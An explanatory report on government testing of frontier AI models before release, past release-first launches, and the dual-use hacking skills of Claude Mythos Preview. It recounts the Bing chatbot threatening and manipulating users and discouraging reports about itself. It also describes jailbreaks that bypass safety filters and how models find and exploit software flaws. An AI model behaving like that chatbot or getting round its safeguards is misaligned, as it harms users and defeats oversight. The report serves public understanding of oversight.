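# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and the end of release-first launches

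## What a frontier model release is, and what governments ask to see

For most of the history of commercial AI, the company that trained a model decided alone when to release it to the public. That changed in the United States in 2026, when the most capable American models went to the federal government before they went to ordinary customers. This arrangement is largely voluntary and partly classified. People who describe it use the words "release", "access" and "review" loosely, so the terms need some care.

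A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for governing such models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have skills dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because dangerous skills can emerge unexpectedly in training, and many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. The US government has since adopted a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

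### From the end of training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development as a series of overlapping stages, so "the end of training" is not a precise moment. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns broad knowledge from a very large amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower sets of examples and by rewarding good outputs, alternating between training and testing until the test results meet the specification. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access, or a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. The resulting system is distinct from the model itself. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models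 with an interface and content processing.

Testing a model "before release" can mean testing different things. Early testers may examine a version that the lab later changes. Later testers see something close to the product, but little time remains to act on what they find. Testers who receive only the finished system learn what its filters stop rather than what the underlying model can do. The pre-release period ends at general release, when any ordinary customer can use the model, though monitoring and updates continue afterward.

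### The forms a release takes, and which of them a lab can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems with every component public. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. The forms of release below matter most for a frontier model in 2026.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the lab can still withdraw |
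|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The lab's own staff and automated processes | All use of the model |
| Selected partners | Organisations the lab has admitted | Access, partner by partner |
| Paid interface | Customers whose software sends requests to the model | Access, for one account or for all |
| Consumer product | Anyone who signs up | Access, for one account or for all |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who has obtained a copy | Its own official copy, but no one else's |

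Internal use is easy to overlook because it needs no launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a kind of deployment in its own right. It cites the example of the AI lab Anthropic, whose staff made wide use of its Mythos model in the later stages of development, before any outside release. Anthropic put their average productivity gain at fourfold. Models at this stage can write a lab's code, generate training data and help to build their successors. Outsiders see little of this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicines, for which a company must submit trial protocols and results to the US drug regulator before and during testing. Governments generally have no such view of AI models that run only inside a lab, so a review tied to the launch date misses a period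 when the model is already in use.

Staged release is the usual name for giving a model first to a lab's own staff, then to chosen partners, and then to larger groups, with checks or repairs in between. In 2026 the stages are mostly groups of users, but in an older sense of the term they were versions of the model. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and studied the possible harms along the way.

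The paid interface, usually called an API (application programming interface), lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some labs also let customers adapt the model through it. A consumer product such as a chatbot reaches more people but gives each of them less control. In both cases the model normally stays on servers that the lab controls or rents, so the lab can withdraw access. It can see who is asking for what, limit how fast they ask, close an account, or replace the model for everyone at once.

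Withdrawing a model prevents future use, but users keep the answers they have already received and can use them to train other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A lab also has to keep the model's files from leaking. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, intending to publish the files later. Solaiman records that the files leaked after 12 days.

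Those files hold the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, since users can copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer being able to see or influence what they do. Hosting sites can take a model down, which according to Bengio and colleagues hinders casual misusers, but it does not stop a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a correction. Open weights have considerable benefits, particularly for researchers and firms that could never afford to train a leading model, and for weak models those benefits may well outweigh the risk. But open-weight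 models are no longer weak. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that they lag the best closed models by six months to a year. If that is right, a capability that worries officials in a closed model today may be available for download within about a year, whatever they agree with the lab that had it first.

### What reviewers look for

Governments are mostly interested in dual-use capabilities, which are skills that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can find flaws in software may help the software's owner fix them or an attacker exploit them. A reviewer cannot simply ask a lab to remove such a skill, because the lab's honest customers are paying for it.

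Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other tools that person has. Suppose 20 of 100 novices can carry out a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 35 of another 100 can do it with the internet and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that can answer every question in an exam may still provide almost no uplift if a textbook would have helped the same people equally well. Policymakers apply similar reasoning to whole releases when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that this approach can miss a large total risk that builds up over a series of releases, each of which adds an acceptably small amount.

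Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It can be simple, since users can still sometimes obtain harmful material by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A reviewer therefore needs to find out both what the model could do for a malicious user without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

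### The government bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. The NIST web pages *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and *Careers at CAISSI* use a newer name for the center, but it announced its 2026 agreements with the labs as CAISI.

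The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government research organisation that tests AI models. Official pages differ on its parent department. The institute's own website lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's central page on the institute lists the Cabinet Office.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the agency may want access to models outside that category. It also reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part in the government's testing programme.

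### Four degrees of visibility

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote about giving regulators "visibility" into frontier development, which they treated as separate from the power to enforce standards or grant licences. Public discussion since then has often conflated the two. It helps to distinguish degrees of visibility.

The least a government can get is advance notice that a model exists and of roughly when the lab plans to launch it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, provides for a voluntary version of this, in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. Notice alone gives officials time to prepare but very little information about the model.

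Documents and test results are more useful. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a report on each model that includes how the developer has used it and expects to use it. Labs also publish a system card with a model, which describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. All of these depend on what the developer decided to measure and how candidly it reported the results. Charnock and colleagues found that neither the California law nor the European code specifies what a lab should disclose about internal deployments. They suggest details an official might want to know, such as how long models run without a human steering them and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

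Hands-on access lets officials ask the model their own questions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that its staff can see the underlying capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given both CAISI and UK AISI non-public versions of the filters that screen their models' traffic. The government testers found ways around the filters that the labs had not yet found and so could not have documented, including jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request. The labs used the findings to strengthen the filters.

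Notice, documents and hands-on access do not by themselves give a government the power to block a launch. The lab still decides whether to release the model and, where access is voluntary, whether to grant access at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. In the United States, the June order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of releases. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified gaps that this could leave: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Outsiders have had difficulty judging how serious these gaps are. The White House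 completed its voluntary testing framework in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the text was still not public.

A say over whether a lab releases a model, or to whom, gives a government authority as well as knowledge. The clearest form would be a licence, which Anderljung and colleagues discussed as one option. The June order contains one weaker form, which lets developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that may use a covered frontier model before the public does. The government has also gone much further outside the order's voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with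 advanced cyber capabilities.

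## How labs used to launch: release first, correct later

Before the US government began asking to see models early, most leading labs used release-first launches. They decided on their own to make a model widely available, then corrected problems as they appeared in use. This practice formed in late 2022 and 2023. A few years earlier, OpenAI had taken a more cautious approach with a much weaker model, and much of the research community mocked the approach.

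### GPT-2, the early exception

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Given an opening line, it could write about a page of coherent text, but only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that the decision might be wrong. It expected that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway, so it hoped at most to gain time for discussion.

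Much of the discussion was about OpenAI. The Next Web collected the reactions, including a joke by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether we should stop making babies. Another researcher complained that journalists had seen results from the large model early while no researcher he knew had. Others objected that withholding a model made the work harder to check. But an analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy mostly welcomed an attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if this particular work was not especially risky.

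In May 2019 OpenAI began publishing the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. It also shared the unreleased full model with four research organisations. By August OpenAI could report that, in research by its partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to generate propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI decided to publish the full model partly because readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next smaller model's 6.72, and it reasoned that publishing the largest version would add little. When it published that version in November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

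The delay's effect is hard to judge. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the full-size model remained unavailable to the public partly because those groups also withheld their copies. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes a 2019 comment by the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted that a staged release was useful for a model so easy to replicate but thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of its own language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. The precedent had little influence for several years. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing a model, adding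 safeguards and then releasing it.

### ChatGPT and the case for iterative deployment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, staff ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, had not realised it had launched.

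OpenAI (2022) acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, followed harmful instructions or showed bias, and that its filter would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. The company asked users to report problems and offered contest prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It called the launch a step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, which meant using the experience from each release to improve the next. As evidence that this worked, it said lessons from its earlier models GPT-3 and Codex had helped shape ChatGPT's safeguards.

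One argument for releasing first is that real use reveals faults that tests miss, since a few dozen testers cannot try everything that a million strangers will. A lab can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. In its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would be better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave the same reason for "launching products early and often" in the essay *Three Observations*.

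If this is right, holding a model back prevents people from learning from its use. But the argument holds only if the harm from each fault is small enough to bear while the lab learns, the lab can see the harm, the lab or its users can undo it, and corrections arrive faster than the damage spreads. OpenAI states a version of the first condition in its essay, where it wants people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A later OpenAI plan calls for the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed, so that safety and society's resilience can keep pace. That is in slight tension with the idea that early release alone will give society enough time.

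The argument also assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states this explicitly. The company reasoned that if AGI arrived in one jump, labs should prepare by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need, which is how it now explains the GPT-2 decision. If progress is continuous, it reasoned, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account of GPT-2 and argued that its gradual release was already iterative, The Decoder reported. If so, a lab can deploy a model iteratively without opening it to everybody on the first day, by releasing it in small steps and pausing between them.

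ChatGPT met the conditions only in part. Users complained about political bias, and in December, within weeks of launch, OpenAI revised its guidelines for the people who rated the model's answers. The false answers were just as visible but much harder to correct. OpenAI had explained at launch that its training process had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. So although OpenAI could update the model quickly, it did not necessarily know what update would correct the false answers.

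Deliberate misuse was harder to detect. In a 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited reports that people had used ChatGPT to create malware, phishing campaigns and obscene material involving children. Someone who gets a usable phishing email has no reason to press the feedback button, so OpenAI could not count on users to report misuse as they did bias. It could still search its own records for people misusing the model, because the model ran on servers it controlled.

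### Bing, and a fault that users had already reported

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It released the chatbot as a limited preview, but the preview had testers in more than 169 countries. In an April account of its safety work, Microsoft (2023) said it had used state-of-the-art methods to identify, measure and mitigate potential harms before release.

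Despite those methods, the chatbot insulted some users' looks, threatened their reputations and compared people to Hitler, as O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* for the Associated Press. The best-known case was a two-hour conversation on 14 February with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose acknowledged that he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone.

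Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. On 17 February, ten days after the launch and three days after Roose's conversation, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced. The limit stopped conversations before these tendencies usually appeared, but left the underlying model unchanged. It had little effect on most users, since the great majority found their answers within five exchanges. In the following weeks Microsoft raised the session limit to six and let users choose between a more precise and a more creative tone.

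Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that faults like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). He had a point, since few testers would think to spend two hours provoking a search engine, but users had already run into similar behaviour before the launch. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. A Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told the user that they were irrelevant and doomed, and that reporting it was useless because nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what Roose and others later saw. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, which it had been testing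 in India since late 2020, and said that the experience had informed the new product. One observer who read the forum thread noted that the Microsoft representative answering it had no idea what was going on.

I think this weakens Scott's point more than it refutes it.

Real use exposed the fault, but the complaint does not seem to have reached anyone who could act on it until a newspaper columnist had the same experience. Two later reports suggest that Microsoft had other warnings. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing (Dixit, 2023, *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). In 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a required safety review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a former OpenAI researcher's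 recollection that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

Bing nevertheless comes closest to meeting the conditions for a release-first launch. The harm was mostly distress and embarrassment, users published the transcripts themselves, and Microsoft could change the product for everyone in a day.

### LLaMA, which Meta could not take back

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* announced a family of language models on 24 February 2023, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence, so that people without large computing budgets could study problems such as bias and false answers. By early March someone had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

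Meta had restricted the model to selected researchers but had given them the files, so one careless or defiant recipient was enough to make it available to everyone. OpenAI had taken a similar risk when it shared the full GPT-2 with its partners, but there were only four partner organisations and the model was weaker.

Meta could not impose a fix like Bing's five-exchange limit, because it could not alter or withdraw the copies already in circulation. Blumenthal and Hawley drew the same contrast with centralised models in their letter, and complained that Meta had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment before the release. ChatGPT refused their request for a note from a supposed son begging for money, but LLaMA wrote one.

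By June, the senators could point to only modest harms. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down a chatbot built on it because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators also granted that open models help researchers find and repair weaknesses, and that concentrating AI in a few firms carries risks. Meta told reporters that it would continue its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), and in July it deliberately made the successor, Llama 2, available for download. LLaMA's release could not be undone, but it did not cause a disaster, most likely because the model was not capable enough to cause one.

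### Promises to test first

Labs did not launch everything this way. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, according to the model's system card, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves, and found them ineffective at both. Microsoft later told the British government that a joint safety board with OpenAI had also reviewed GPT-4, under a process the companies set up in 2021.

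But the new Bing was already running on a version of GPT-4, and Microsoft's preview users had been talking to it for five weeks while OpenAI was still preparing its own launch. If the New Yorker's account of India is correct, the joint review existed at the time and Microsoft went ahead without it, which suggests that a lab's review binds its partners only as far as they choose to follow it.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, that would cover biological and cyber risks. A few months after the LLaMA leak, they also promised to protect unreleased weights and to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations.

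These promises had gaps that mattered later. They covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, and each company judged for itself whether a model qualified. They set no deadline for the reports, and they gave the government no right to see a model and no penalty to impose if a company launched without testing.

### The late and missing reports of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said this was an experimental release. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback. She said the company had already done safety testing and would publish a report at general availability.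 The first card was short, and outside experts criticised how little it disclosed about dangerous capabilities.

Doshi's explanation applies the reasoning behind iterative deployment to the paperwork as well. It would be more persuasive if access to the model had been limited. When anyone with a free account can use a model, the label "experimental" reflects the lab's confidence in it but gives little indication of how many people are exposed.

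OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card with GPT-4.1, which it released through its API on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, which OpenAI had already documented. OpenAI also opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

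This position is partly reasonable, since the 2023 commitments applied to models that advanced the frontier, and a full report on every minor release would tell readers little. But the lab decides which releases are minor, and outsiders have trouble checking that decision without the information a report would contain. Neither launch is known to have caused serious harm, and a missing report does not show that a lab skipped its tests. Without a report, though, the public had to take the lab's word about the tests, for some weeks in Google's case.

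### The kind of harm that had not been tried

The faults that labs fixed successfully after launch mostly involved tone, bias and unwanted content in models they hosted themselves. Users noticed these faults, had reason to complain, and were usually no worse off once the lab had changed the system. False answers persisted through many updates, and labs could not take back model weights that had leaked.

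None of these launches tested release-first on a model that could help many people do serious damage quickly. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, and an attacker uses it to destroy patient records. The attacker will not report the problem, so the lab may learn of it from the news. Closing the account or retraining the model will not restore the records. None of the conditions for correcting later are met, even though the lab still has full control of its servers. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills were too dangerous for a general release, and gave the model to selected organisations instead.

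## Why skill at repairing software is also skill at attacking it

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Those same improvements made it better at repairing software, so a lab that trains a model to program better will tend to make it better at attacking software too.

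### The work that defenders and attackers share

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might accept a number from a stranger without checking that it is in the expected range. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a correction that removes it.

People looking for flaws in software start by reading its code, but there is usually too much to read all of it with equal care. In Anthropic's tests, the model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that handled data from the internet or checked users' identities got a 5. Anthropic then had many copies of the model work on different files, starting with the most promising.

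Reading the code leads to a hypothesis, typically that the programmer assumed something that an outsider could make false. Many such hypotheses are wrong because another part of the program rules the case out, so the investigator has to run the program to see whether the flaw appears. Mythos Preview did this in an isolated environment, where it could try an idea, look at the result and try again.

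A confirmed flaw may still be trivial, such as a crash that affects one user in a million. Anthropic had another copy of the model filter out reports that were correct but unimportant, and it hired security experts to check the rest before sending them on. The experts had reviewed 198 reports by April. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and was within one level in 98%.

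Up to this point, the work is the same whatever the investigator intends. Defender and attacker each end up with a confirmed flaw, its location and an estimate of how serious it is. A defender then writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and gets it to users. An attacker instead writes an exploit, which can require combining several flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained that a number of the flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox would have let an attacker take over the browser only in combination with others.

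A model could in principle be good at finding and patching flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic had such a model in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla classed as high-severity. The same model rarely succeeded in writing a working exploit by itself. Anthropic pointed out this gap in March, and a month later it announced Mythos Preview, which could both find flaws and exploit them.

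Even the last step, writing a working exploit, serves defence as well as attack. Software maintainers receive many plausible but false reports of flaws, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access, found that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair first.

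A published patch helps attackers because it shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was, and it protects only the people who have installed it. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could turn a public notice of a flaw and its patch into a working exploit with no human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

### Why a filter cannot always tell the two apart

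A filter on a model's traffic can examine the request, the answer and perhaps the earlier conversation. That is enough to identify misuse when the wording reveals the purpose, as when someone asks for help extorting a named hospital. But Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in a program. A criminal could send the same prompt and files, because much of the world's most important software is open source and anyone can download the code.

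Asking for an exploit is more suspicious, but it does not prove bad intent. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and a tester's requests may match an intruder's word for word. The filter cannot verify that a contract authorizes the work, even if the user mentions one.

When a lab makes the filter stricter to stop more attackers, it also obstructs more defenders. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the restricted release, Anthropic said it expected new safeguards to interfere with some security professionals' legitimate work, and it promised them a way to apply for exemptions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that vetting these users lets the company block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders. In October Anthropic expanded the scheme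 to three tiers of access, with looser filters for users who qualify.

With vetting, access depends on who is asking rather than what they ask for. That is probably a better basis, because a security firm's identity is easier to verify than the purpose of a piece of code. But vetting works only if the vetted person is the one using the account, and by November British officials were reporting attacks through illegally resold access to AI models.

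### What Anthropic reported in April, and what others measured

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an outsider crash machines remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The search that turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

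Carlini and colleagues also described engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training who asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, not a controlled measurement, but it is some evidence of uplift, meaning how much the model helps people do what they otherwise couldn't. Counts of flaws don't provide that evidence.

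Outsiders could verify little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of a document. These will let Anthropic show later that it had the document in April, but not that the document is correct.

Tests with fixed tasks are easier to judge. Anthropic repeated an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had tried to exploit known flaws in Firefox. It also ran the model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks built mainly by university researchers that became available only after the announcement. The British government's testers used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which they estimate a human expert would need 20 hours to take over.

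| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in Firefox 147 | 181 working exploits | 2 by Opus 4.6 | The set-up left out the browser's outer defences |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome | Full control of the engine for 21 flaws | None by any other model in the standard set-up | The model received the patch for each flaw |
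| ExploitGym: 898 known flaws | 157 working exploits | 15 by Opus 4.6 | The model received a description of each flaw, and some defences were off |
| The Last Ones: a 32-step attack | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview | The model began with access to the network, and nobody defended it |

The ExploitGym result is better than it looks, because its designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of takeover the test requires. The right-hand column matters more. In the first three tests the model did not have to find the flaw, so the results measure how well it could turn a known flaw into an attack. The simulated network required a long series of different steps, but no one was watching for an intruder.

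UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings probably carried particular weight with governments because they came from a public body with no model to sell.

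In May the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier Mythos result, so OpenAI was only weeks behind.

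The same study tracked the length of tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts take to do them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Only six of the study's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer show how far beyond eight hours the model's ability extended.

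### The dispute over how large the jump was

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who still co-led the president's council of science advisers, was sceptical at first. In the weeks after the announcement, he suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem with its safety claims, according to *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. There was some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was describing its own product, almost nobody could check the flaws, and OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2 had mostly not come true.

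Sacks later argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and praised OpenAI for making it widely available, writing that it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". This is a reasonable objection to restricting access, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts. If a model at that level was valuable to defenders, Anthropic had not raised a false alarm about the capability, whether or not it was right to hold the model back.

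In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the argument by compiling the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI thought some people had rated the two models equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

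It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI looked at 21 prominent organisations and found that the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might also have found many more flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may well be easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result suggests that Mythos Preview's lead was smaller than it appeared, but doesn't show that it had no lead.

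Mythos Preview also found little in curl, a widely used piece of software for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Curl is a single project, and an unusually well-inspected one, but a model far better at finding flaws would probably have found more that the other tools had missed.

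Firefox provides evidence on the other side. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had publicised Mythos Preview's abilities in April, examined Mozilla's figures in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Mozilla made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had Opus 4.6 and better tools for running it. In April, when it also had Mythos Preview, it made 423. Wiblin inferred that the tools and the new model had each made a large difference. But he withdrew his earlier description of Mythos Preview as able to break into almost any computer on Earth. He acknowledged that Anthropic had not shown that the model could chain together enough flaws to get into fully updated and well-protected systems, and that iPhones are especially hard targets.

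Epoch AI seems right to separate discovering flaws from exploiting them. The jump in exploitation is well supported, and it is more worrying than the gain in discovery because a flaw harms nobody until someone can use it. The gain in discovery may have been mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. That would still matter, because people have to check what the models report.

### A capability that officials expected every lab to have

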